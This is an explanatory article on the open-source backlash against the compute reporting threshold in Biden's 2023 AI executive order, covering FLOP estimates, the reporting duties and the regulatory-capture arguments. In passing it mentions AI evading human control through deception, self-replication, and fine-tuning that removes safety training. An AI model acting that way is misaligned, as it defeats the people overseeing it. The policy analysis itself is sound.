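# Open-source criticism of the compute reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI

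## Background: open-weight models and US policy in October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about the largest AI models they were training or planned to train, with an interim threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training. It also ordered a public consultation on powerful models that anyone can download. Advocates of open-source AI, who want developers to publish their models for others to use and change, objected. They called the threshold arbitrary, expected it to cover small developers eventually, and suspected that reporting requirements would lead to limits on publishing. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

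### Training, weights and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training as a repeated process in which developers expose a model to a large amount of data and its parameters adapt to that data. For a language model, the kind behind a chatbot, the data are text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the result is a file of numbers that can answer questions, translate or write code. The order similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's output in response to an input (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and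 Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023, archive copy in AGORA).

Anyone with the file containing a model's weights, some fairly standard code and enough hardware can run the model. Most of the best-known developers in 2023 kept this file on their own servers and sold access to the model. A company that works this way can filter requests, cut off a user, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. People in the open-weight movement usually call these models "open-source", a term they borrowed from software.

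Posting the weights is irreversible in practice. A developer who regrets a release can take down its own copy, but copies on other people's machines keep working without any connection to the developer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) groups trained models with data and algorithms as goods that are hard to control because they are easy to share and one person can use them without depriving another. The paper makes this point to explain why governments might prefer to regulate chips, which are physical objects that can be counted.

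Those other people can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers themselves use fine-tuning to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on a set of open-weight models from Meta, describes how the company did this. Meta first pretrained the model on a huge body of text, then fine-tuned it on sample dialogues, and then on human judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety training took place during fine-tuning. One sample dialogue pairs a request for a brutal, profane insult with a polite refusal.

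A model's tendency to refuse requests is stored in the same weights as its other behavior, so anyone who has the weights can weaken or remove it by training the model further on different examples. The order (Federal Register, 2023) names the removal of safeguards as a security risk of publishing weights. Such further training, called fine-tuning, usually takes around 1% of the computation used for pretraining, according to Heim and Koessler, and took about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Llama 2 users who disliked the safety training did not need to undo it, because Meta published the pretrained version alongside the chat version.

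Fine-tuning is also the main reason people want open weights. A business or university that cannot afford to pretrain a large model can adapt a published one to its own language, records or research question, without asking the developer or sending its data to anyone. Security officials worry about this same adaptability, and no setting in the file can block the uses they fear while allowing the ones people want.

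### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as additions or multiplications on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, not its speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in data centres at the time. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at that rate. Large training runs use thousands of such chips for weeks or months.

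For language models there is a standard estimate that needs only two inputs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token in the forward pass, the computer multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. It then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, or four per weight, bringing the total to six. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the operations count each time. In 2020, before the order, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had already given the figure of roughly six operations per parameter for each training token, leaving out some smaller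 amounts of computation that depend on the length of the text.

The largest Llama 2 model makes a convenient example. Touvron and colleagues report 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, so the estimate is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The line in the order was about 120 times higher.

The paper's hardware data provide a check on this figure. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 A100 chip-hours, which would come to about 1.9 × 10^24 operations at the chip's top speed. Chips in large runs never reach that speed because they spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% of top speed as the typical range, and the 6-times rule implies 43% here. The two methods use different data and agree about as closely as a threshold set at a power of ten requires.

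Training compute appealed to people who draft rules partly because a developer can estimate it roughly before training starts, from the number of parameters and the amount of data it plans to use. Developers would make this estimate anyway, because a run may occupy tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. Tests of what a model can do have to wait until the model exists. Compute is also a single number that takes little effort to calculate. Heim and Koessler add that an outside party such as a cloud provider could verify it without seeing the model's design or data, and that a developer cannot easily get around it, because cutting the compute with the same methods produces a weaker model.

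Heim and Koessler also point out that training runs using more compute cost more. They estimate that chip rental costs about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and about $7 million for a run of 10^25, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. These estimates assume a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which they call rather optimistic. This matters to the dispute with the open-source movement because a threshold of 10^26 would spare startups and university laboratories, at least at the prices of the time. Although Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, they call compute a very crude proxy for risk and think it should decide only which models deserve a closer look.

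### Washington in 2023

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, having received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first Llama (Meta, 2023). The new model was free for research and commercial use, though an acceptable use policy prohibited certain purposes. According to Touvron and colleagues, the largest version nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, scoring 68.9 against 70.0, but was well behind it on programming. OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, scored far higher on MMLU, at 86.4. Meta also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but delayed its release because it had not had time for enough red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

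Meta argued that openness was safer because many developers and researchers could stress-test a published model and fix the problems they found. The announcement cited the company's experience with open software but gave no measurements. Meta also published a statement of support whose signatories included Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Paul Graham and Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Julien Chaumond, chief technology officer of Hugging Face, a website where developers post models. Open release had become a business position as well as a research custom, and investors in small AI companies had reason to follow US policy on it.

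The White House had been talking mostly to the large developers. *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that officials met the chief executives of Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and that seven AI companies voluntarily agreed in July to follow the administration's guidelines. Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that make them, and those companies can choose how far to comply. If the administration wanted information from every developer of a very large model, it would need a mandatory requirement.

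One compulsory scheme already under discussion would have required a licence to use large amounts of AI computing power, so that government could act before a dangerous model existed. Sastry and colleagues call this idea prominent, and they also record the objections that licensing would raise barriers to competition, concentrate power, and invite regulatory capture, in which large incumbents shape the rules to burden smaller rivals. Several of these authors worked at OpenAI and most are sympathetic to governing AI through compute, so the open-source camp did not compile this list of objections.

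That camp saw licensing as a threat to open release itself, beyond any cost it might add. A licence attaches conditions to a known holder, who can lose it for breaking them. Once a model's weights are published, people without a licence can hold copies, and a regulator cannot control those copies by revoking a licence. An agency that wanted to control a model after its release would therefore have an obvious reason to forbid the release. A modest reporting duty could look alarming in the autumn of 2023 because the government could later use the same threshold to decide which developers needed permission, and the people who feared this had no way of knowing whether it would.

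### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. Biden could tell departments to write guidelines, run tests and draft regulations, and he could set deadlines for them. He could not pass a general privacy law, so the order called on Congress to do that. He also could not appropriate money, so the order told the Energy Department to build its tools for evaluating AI models only as far as the law and available funds allowed. The order's definition of an agency excluded the independent regulatory agencies, which the president has less control over, and the order mostly "encouraged" them to help.

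Biden needed a statute to make private companies report, because they are not part of the executive branch. He used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. His order directed the Commerce Department to require the reports "in accordance with" that Act. The reporting duty could therefore take effect without a vote in Congress. It also meant that a measure about commercial software, and possibly about files that people give away, rested on a law about defence production.

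A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148 (legal notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). A further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, required White House officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. Nobody could count on a revocation in October 2023, so developers had to read Biden's order as one that might last and expand.

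Two provisions of the executive order set off the dispute. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on their work on the most powerful models, with an interim threshold of 10^26 training operations, but did not require them to get permission to train or publish models. Section 4.6 told the Commerce Department to consult the public on the risks and benefits of such models with widely available weights, and to send the President a report with policy recommendations within 270 days.

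## How the reporting rule worked

The reporting rule took up about a page of an order that ran to nearly 20,000 words. Section 4.2(a) told the Secretary of Commerce to begin requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024, but did not bind developers directly. To find out whether it would have to report, a developer needed to read three passages together: the definition in section 3(k), the list of required information in section 4.2(a) and the numbers in section 4.2(b). Several of the mistakes people made in the first week came from reading only one of these passages, or only the White House's summary.

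### The definition in section 3(k)

The order applied the term "dual-use foundation model" to the models it targeted. Section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data, as a language model predicts the next token), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be a model that someone could easily modify to do so.

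The definition gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets; and evading human control through deception. The words "such as" introduce the list, so other dangers could count too. Paul Scharre, who annotated the order for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called all three examples somewhat speculative, though he thought the best models of the day had shown early signs of these abilities.

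Two parts of the definition are directly relevant to open weights. The first is the phrase "could be easily modified". Scharre explains it by pointing out that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning can remove the safeguards from a model that cost tens of millions to train. The second is the closing sentence, which covers a model even if its developer supplies it with safeguards against dangerous use. Meta, for example, could not have excluded a dangerous model from the definition by training it to refuse dangerous requests.

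"Tens of billions" of parameters is a vague legal minimum. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who favours regulating the most powerful models, read the whole order closely in *On the Executive Order* (2023). He took the phrase to mean 20 billion and wondered how many 19-billion-parameter models would now appear. He thought most of the definition was excellent, but he would have made size a typical feature instead of a requirement, because a 13-billion-parameter model might soon become dangerous.

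### What companies had to tell the government

Companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models, or showed an intent to develop them, had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis. The first covered any current or planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. The second covered who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. The third covered the results of red-team tests and what the companies had done to make the models safer.

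The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

This wording does not clearly require companies to run any tests. Mowshowitz worried that a company might test less if it had to report the results, but he also thought an empty report would look bad enough to encourage testing. Even specialists sometimes overstated the duty. Heim and Koessler write in their introduction that the order requires companies to conduct red-teaming and secure the model weights. In their executive summary, they stay closer to the text and refer to reporting security measures and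 sharing test results.

The order required companies to report to the government but not to get its approval. Scharre noted that it did not specify what would happen if the government found a company's reported safety measures inadequate. Mowshowitz said that in practice the rule let a company do anything, provided it told the government what it had and had not done.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This duty applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", whereas the duty to report on models applied only to "companies", a term missing from the order's list of definitions. A university or a volunteer collective, both of which have trained open-weight models, could therefore have argued that it did not have to report on its model,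 though it would have had to report a large cluster of its own.

### Interim numbers

Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger these duties, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was then to update them "as needed on a regular basis". The numbers that became famous were to apply only until Commerce had set its own:

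| What the condition covered | Interim line |
| --- | --- |
| Any model | more than 10^26 operations of training compute |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations of training compute |
| A computing cluster in a single datacentre, with networking of over 100 gigabits per second | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

According to Scharre, administration officials said they had set the main threshold to capture future systems but not existing ones. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, but Scharre cited leaked information that put it at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. He expected developers to reach the threshold soon, since by his figures the compute used for large models was doubling roughly every ten months. At that pace, compute would grow fivefold in just under two years.

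The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because it targeted a different kind of model. Tim Fist, another of the CNAS annotators, said it was aimed at narrow, application-specific systems, which he thought offered one of the clearer ways to do serious harm with AI in the near term. His example was an AI system for finding therapeutic drugs that researchers could "run in reverse" to look for harmful compounds. Many such models would have needed far less compute than a frontier chatbot. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train, so a training run of the same size on DNA sequences would have crossed the biological threshold. The order did not say how much of the training data had to be DNA for the data to count as "primarily" biological.

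In the argument over open models, the duty to revise the threshold could be seen as a strength or a risk. Scharre presented it as an answer to the objection that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The law firm Covington & Burling treated it as a reason for caution, telling clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, but that their scope could grow because the agency had discretion over the technical conditions. Section 4.2(b) does not specify whether Commerce should raise or lower the threshold, or by how much. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, later drafted a permanent rule.

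### The duty on cloud providers

Section 4.2(c) covered foreigners who rent American computers. It rested on a different legal basis, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. It required Commerce to propose regulations within 90 days. American cloud companies would have to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information or lose the right to resell.

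Until Commerce decided which models had such potential, the order again used 10^26 operations, but here the model also had to be trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. Fist pointed out that because both conditions had to hold, a foreign developer could avoid a report by renting a smaller cluster and taking longer to train an equally capable model. He put the American share of the cloud market at 70% or more, so the government could still have learned about a good deal of foreign training through the clause, at least by developers unwilling to wait longer. The clause did not cover American developers renting American chips, who came under the ordinary reporting duty.

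### From operations to models, chip-hours and dollars

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2 with about 1/120 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. To reach 10^26 operations with the same 70 billion parameters, it would have needed about 238 trillion training tokens instead of 2 trillion. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the threshold with about 33 trillion tokens.

Turning operations into chip time depends on how fast the chip works, and one chip has several speeds. The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can handle numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to multiply. The chip can also skip part of the work when a model's weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern, a feature known as sparsity. Nvidia's datasheet of February 2023 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, with a footnote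 explaining that this figure assumes sparsity and that the speed without it is half as high. Lockwood, a hardware reference site, gives the two speeds side by side, with 989.4 trillion for ordinary "dense" work. The differences matter a great deal for both the model line and the cluster line:

| H100 arithmetic | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
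| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 67 | 415 million | 1.5 million |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 28 million | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, sparse | 1,979 | 14 million | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 14 million | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 7 million | 25,000 |

Developers of large language models in 2023 mostly trained in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so the estimate starts from 28 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, in the middle of the range Epoch AI calls typical, the same run takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete it.

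At the $1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed, 70 million chip-hours cost about $126 million, and at an assumed $4 they cost about $280 million. Heim and Koessler's own figure of about $70 million implies 39 million chip-hours, which would require the chips to run at about 72% of their dense 16-bit speed, well above the typical range. The $70 million figure would fit a run in 8-bit arithmetic at 36% utilisation. All of these sums were more than a university laboratory or a newly founded company could afford in 2023, though the price of computation was falling.

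### Readings from the first week

Suhail Doshi, the founder of the image-generation company Playground AI and a fierce opponent of the order, calculated that regulation began at clusters of 50,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.5 million in 32-bit, and at training runs of 414 million H100 hours. His cluster figures match the table if the 16-bit one assumes sparsity. His training figure assumes 32-bit arithmetic, which overstates the chip time nearly 15-fold compared with dense 16-bit arithmetic. At $1.80 an hour, 414 million hours would cost about $750 million. The error weakened his case by making the threshold look much further out of small developers' reach than it was.

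Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, compared the threshold with the compute needed to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and found the threshold roughly 100 times higher. That ratio is right, but his figure for the model's compute, about 5 × 10^24 operations, is six times too high. George Mathew, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, calculated that a cluster with just enough capacity to require reporting would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. This is correct if the cluster always runs at its theoretical maximum. Fist assumed 30% utilisation and got about 40 days.

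Other readers misread the order. David Vorick gave the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations or 10^23 integer operations, but the lower threshold was for models trained on biological data, and both thresholds counted integer and floating-point operations. David Johnston said the government had limited how much mathematics Americans could do, but the order let a company train a model of any size if it reported the run.

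One line-by-line critique gave the threshold as "10^26 floating-point operations (or 0.1 exaflops)". An exaflops is a speed, a billion billion operations per second, whereas 10^26 is a total number of operations. A machine running at 0.1 exaflops would need almost 32 years to perform that many. About a hundred H100s can reach 0.1 exaflops in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so a reader who believed the conversion would have thought that the rule covered a small company's server room. The order's actual threshold for computing clusters was 100 exaflops, a thousand times higher. The same critique described a hypothetical hobbyist in Florida who had to tell the government where his home computer was because he had lent it to a distributed computing project, but the cluster rule covered only machines in a single datacentre.

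The White House was partly to blame for the confusion. Its fact sheet, which many people read before the order, said that developers of any foundation model posing a serious risk to national security would have to notify the government and share their test results. It said these measures would ensure that systems were safe "before companies make them public" but, as Mowshowitz noticed, left out the compute thresholds. Someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have expected an official to judge each model's danger and clear it for release. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, asked how anyone would determine a "serious risk" and whether every fine-tuned version of an open model would have to pass a government test. The order set no such test, but her question about fine-tuned versions identified a real problem with the threshold.

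### What the text left unclear

Heim and Koessler note that there was no standard method for measuring training compute, and that the hardest question was whether to include fine-tuning and other work done after pretraining. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act, which has its own threshold, suggests that developers should count pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The American order gave no such guidance. If the count was cumulative, and someone published the weights of a model above 10^26, then a small company that briefly fine-tuned it would also possess a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations.

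Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, partly because many downstream developers adapt the same model, often repeatedly, and each would otherwise have to measure it again. The drawback is that, by the estimates they cite, improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. In October 2023 no open-weight model was anywhere near the threshold, so nobody had to decide immediately whether to count later training. But the open-source movement depends on people modifying each other's models, so this question mattered more to it than most of what the critics complained about.

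Numerical precision made no difference to the threshold for models. The order counted a multiplication as one operation whether the numbers had 8 bits or 32, and it included integer operations, so a developer could not avoid reporting by switching formats. Precision did affect the threshold for clusters, because the order referred to a "theoretical maximum" speed without specifying the arithmetic. By the figures in the table, the number of H100s needed to trigger a report could range from 25,000 to 1.5 million, depending on the precision assumed. Lennart Heim put it at roughly 50,000, or 25,000 with sparsity, which corresponds to 8-bit arithmetic. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, it would have been about 101,000. The words "for training AI" make the 32-bit reading unlikely, but they do not show which of the others was meant.

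The order's definition of a floating-point operation covered any mathematical operation "or assignment", though an assignment only stores a value. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token does not count assignments. Neil Chilson, a critic of the order, mocked another part of the definition, which described a floating-point number as an "integer of fixed precision" scaled by an exponent. Mowshowitz conceded that a highly competent drafter would have worded it differently, but thought it was good enough.

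A more serious difficulty was how the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), which depends on size and dangerous abilities, fitted with the interim compute threshold in section 4.2(b). Covington read the order as covering only models that both posed a serious risk and met the technical conditions. On this reading, a company could decline to report a huge but harmless model. The text offers some support, since section 4.2(a) requires information about dual-use foundation models, not large models in general.

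But section 4.2(b) also says that, until Commerce defined its conditions, the Secretary should require compliance for "any model" above the line. There are two good reasons to think that compute alone was meant to be enough. First, companies had to report planned training, and nobody can test whether a model is dangerous before it exists. The word "potential" before "dual-use foundation models" makes sense if the threshold stood in for abilities that nobody could yet measure. Second, the biological line would have caught very little if models had to satisfy section 3(k) in full, because a narrow model of DNA or proteins is not useful in a wide range of contexts and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

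The mismatch over size hardly mattered for general language models, because any model above the compute threshold was going to have tens of billions of parameters anyway. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 1,700 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than 800 times as many as Llama 2 used. But a model could meet the size criterion in section 3(k) without reaching the compute threshold. Llama 2 70B had enough parameters but less than a hundredth of the compute, so it did not have to be reported under the interim conditions, however dangerous anyone believed it to be.

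### Reporting on the protection of published weights

The critique that confused exaflops with operations also claimed that the order was "essentially banning fully open source models over 10B parameters", because companies had to report on the measures they took to protect the weights. This was wrong for three reasons. The order's phrase "tens of billions" means more than ten billion. The interim reporting threshold was based on compute, and no open model of that size came close to it. Companies also had to describe their security measures, but the rule did not require them to have any.

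Still, the requirement was a poor fit for open release. A company that had trained a model above the threshold and planned to publish it could have answered every question before publication. It would have had to describe its training plans and how it kept intruders from tampering with the run, and it could have described how it guarded the weights until release. Protection against tampering matters as much for an open developer as for a closed one, because anything an intruder hid in the weights would spread with every copy. After publication, the company could still have named itself as the owner, but it could not have listed everyone who possessed a copy, and it would have had to report that no measures protected the weights.

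Mowshowitz, who defended the order, thought a company could comply by sending an email saying that it had protected a model's weights by posting them on Torrent, a file-sharing system. He was right about the wording of section 4.2(a), because the order allowed publication and set no minimum standard of security. He admitted that such an answer might look bad when said out loud. He also said he would support a ban on publishing such models if the rule led to one, since a company cannot secure something and give it away to everyone who asks.

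## Who objected, and the charge that the order favoured large companies

Most of the order's critics in its first weeks built AI products, invested in startups or published model weights. They argued that the order would entrench the firms that already led the field, above all Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. This concerned them more than how a company would fill in the report.

### Engineers, founders and investors

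Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab and the online-course company Coursera, was among the more measured critics. He complained that using the Defense Production Act, normally a law for wars and emergencies, led officials to view AI as a security issue. He also thought reporting should not be based on training compute, because "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch". He conceded that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source, but he thought it was a step in that direction. Jim Fan, a scientist at Nvidia, repeated the pocket watch comparison and praised the order's guidance on red-teaming. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, compared the threshold to regulating software by its number of lines of code.

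Others wanted to fight the whole order. Doshi promised at least $100,000 towards a lawsuit against any agency that tried to carry out the order, and asked others to match him. He said the fight was about who would own "the oligopoly of superintelligence". Kevin Fisher, who shared Doshi's post, called the order a document written by OpenAI and a few others, but gave no evidence for this.

Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, made a narrower complaint in a syndicated news article in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper. He said that generative AI was in its early days and that governments should not pick the winners by adopting rules only the largest firms could satisfy. He thought officials had heard too little from smaller companies.

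Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had warned that industry leaders were trying to shape regulation to keep AI for themselves. If they succeeded, he said, a few very large companies would control it. A commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal association, applied his warning to Biden's order. But Meta was itself one of the largest technology companies in the world, and it had given away the weights of its Llama 2 model. The dispute was at least as much between companies that published weights and companies that sold access as it was between small companies and large ones.

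That division later shifted. Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and IBM signed Nvidia's open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) lists Meta and Microsoft among its backers. In 2023, critics had accused Microsoft, among other companies, of using regulation to keep others out.

### The letter to President Biden

On 3 November 2023, four days after Biden signed the order, a group of academics, investors and startup heads published an open letter to him. The date comes from *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024), an article by a student on a Minnesota law journal. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posted the letter on X, and his firm sent it to the President. The signatories included Marc Andreessen, LeCun, the economist Tyler Cowen, Amjad Masad of the programming company Replit, Arthur Mensch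 of the French AI developer Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had already written that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

By Mowshowitz's account, the signatories made two complaints. They thought the order's definitions were too broad, especially that of a dual-use foundation model, which they expected to cover small companies' models. They also feared that the order would unduly restrict open-source AI. They argued that American policy had long supported open software, that holding back open models would harm cybersecurity, and that a handful of large companies would dominate the field if developers had to prove their models safe. Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he signed, stressed the security argument in *Open Source AI* (2023), writing that people can find and fix the biases and weaknesses of an open model, whereas closed models often lack oversight.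 According to Le, the group also offered to discuss with the administration how to regulate without stunting open-source development.

Mowshowitz thought the letter was far better than most of the earlier reactions, but he wanted to know what the signatories would change. He asked which of the definition's three dangers, from weapons to the evasion of human control, a small company should be free to create without telling anyone what precautions it was taking. The signatories had not proposed their own definition.

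Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, offered a possible answer in *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (2023), an essay that directed readers to the letter. He claimed that even poor language models could already do everything on the list, as could the internet without them. If so, the definition would cover every model. But it required a high level of performance, and for weapons the model had to make the work substantially easier for non-experts. A model that merely repeated what a web search would find did not obviously qualify. The signatories had a stronger argument about size, because only the interim compute threshold excluded models like the largest Llama 2, and Commerce could change that threshold.

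### The argument for regulatory capture

According to the charge of regulatory capture, large companies advise officials on a new rule that then burdens smaller companies more. Complying with the rule takes lawyers, record-keeping and staff, which cost about the same whatever the size of the company. A large company can easily cover the expense, but a startup has much less money, and some founders or their investors give up. The large companies end up with fewer rivals, whether or not they intended this when they advised the government.

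Sinofsky illustrated this with an imaginary history of databases. In it, the government of the 1970s worries that large databases will hold more knowledge than any human, so it allows only IBM to build them freely. Everyone else must stay below a certain size or submit to rules so burdensome that no small company can raise the money to compete. IBM helped write those rules, so it has a head start and knows all the officials. Sinofsky was sure that the real IBM would gladly have advised on controlling databases or personal computers if anyone in government had shown an interest.

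The critics had good evidence that large companies had better access. Le writes that the administration met "repeatedly and exclusively" with leaders of big technology companies before the order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress in May 2023 that the technology could go badly wrong, and had called for licensing. Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had also supported licensing by an independent government body. Ng concluded from the lobbying that large companies might be able to influence regulation in their favour.

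The investors were partly responsible for the imbalance. Casado said most AI engineers and founders had watched the debate from afar because they were busy with their companies. Ben Horowitz, the other founder of Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios in February 2024 that his side had not participated enough in the first round and that this was "definitely our fault". Congress had also heard from Andreessen and Casado, who gave written statements to the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that a bipartisan group of senators held with people from industry and universities.

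It is harder to show that the large companies obtained the rule they wanted. Sinofsky admitted he had no idea where the numbers in section 4.2 came from. He guessed that people who had testified before Congress had chosen limits that would not disturb their own plans. Officials said they aimed to cover future systems but not existing ones. That would also have spared the leading companies' current models, but their next models would have been the first covered. Altman and Smith had asked for licensing, which the order did not include. The order came closer to another of Altman's positions, that government should regulate established companies working on powerful models without damaging competition.

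Mowshowitz was confident that Altman had not arranged the threshold. He also pointed to Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff in charge of AI policy, whom a Politico profile had described as deeply worried about the power of Big Tech. Reed was therefore unlikely to draft rules for the large companies' benefit. Sinofsky thought it a bad sign that the order put a political official in charge instead of a technologist. That may be a fair objection, but it is separate from the charge that the order favoured large companies.

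Casado made the charge at the Senate forum's session on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023. In his *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that calls for restraint and licensing would lead to rules that "incumbent behemoths will exploit" at the expense of startups. He ranked domination of AI by a few large corporations among the most dangerous risks for Americans. He also wrote that a ban on open-source AI would shut out academic researchers who could not afford to train large models themselves, and warned that heavy regulation could let China take the lead.

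Casado objected to "prohibiting or inhibiting" open-source AI, but he did not mention the executive order or its threshold. He argued that open models are safe by comparing them to open software, where thousands of people can read the code and spot mistakes. But people cannot read model weights in that way. Casado responded that recent advances had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reason, but he cited no research to support this.

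Horowitz was blunter in his interview with Axios, calling parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". But the order's only measure specific to open models was to start the public consultation, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. People could reasonably suspect that restrictions would follow, but a request for evidence imposed no costs on startups. Horowitz also thought the compute threshold was too difficult to enforce. He proposed authenticating online content with digital keys, which might help people recognise fakes but would not help the government identify who was training powerful models.

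### Who would have paid

The cost argument fails if small companies do not have to comply. A startup spending $1 million on a run would have used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to reach the threshold, so it would not have had to report. Suppose a report cost $100,000 in staff time and legal fees. That would have added 10% to the cost of the startup's run, which is the kind of burden the critics had in mind. A run of 10^26 operations, which would have had to be reported, would have cost about $126 million on the lower of the estimates given earlier, so the report would have added less than 0.1%.

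Defenders of the order also argued that reporting would be a small burden. Someone at Midjourney, an image-generation company, said a single report would be a negligible burden for a company spending $50 million on a training run. Mowshowitz asked whether anyone could name a part of the report that would be hard to write. He added that if a company could not put the information together, he would not trust it to take other precautions with a model of that size.

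The biological threshold is an exception that neither side said much about. It was a thousand times lower than the general one, so at the same prices a run that reached it would have cost about $126,000, and a $100,000 report would have nearly doubled that. A small biotechnology company could well have trained such a model. Katie Link, who worked on biology models at Hugging Face, worried about the order's effect on biological research and open science. Mowshowitz expected the registration of such models to matter little, and asked what harm it would do if Google had to register its next AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. But a report would burden Google less than it would a laboratory with ten employees.

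Sinofsky counted 29 senior government posts with some part in carrying out the order, and argued that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. He said new companies already struggled with the security and privacy certifications needed to sell ordinary software. This was his best evidence of a fixed cost, but it had little to do with the reporting rule, under which companies reported to the Commerce Department. The order mostly told the other departments to write their own reports and guidance, and Sinofsky described much of it as routine government work. Le likewise predicts that reporting will hurt startups because they rarely have compliance staff, but does not give the threshold that exempted nearly all of them.

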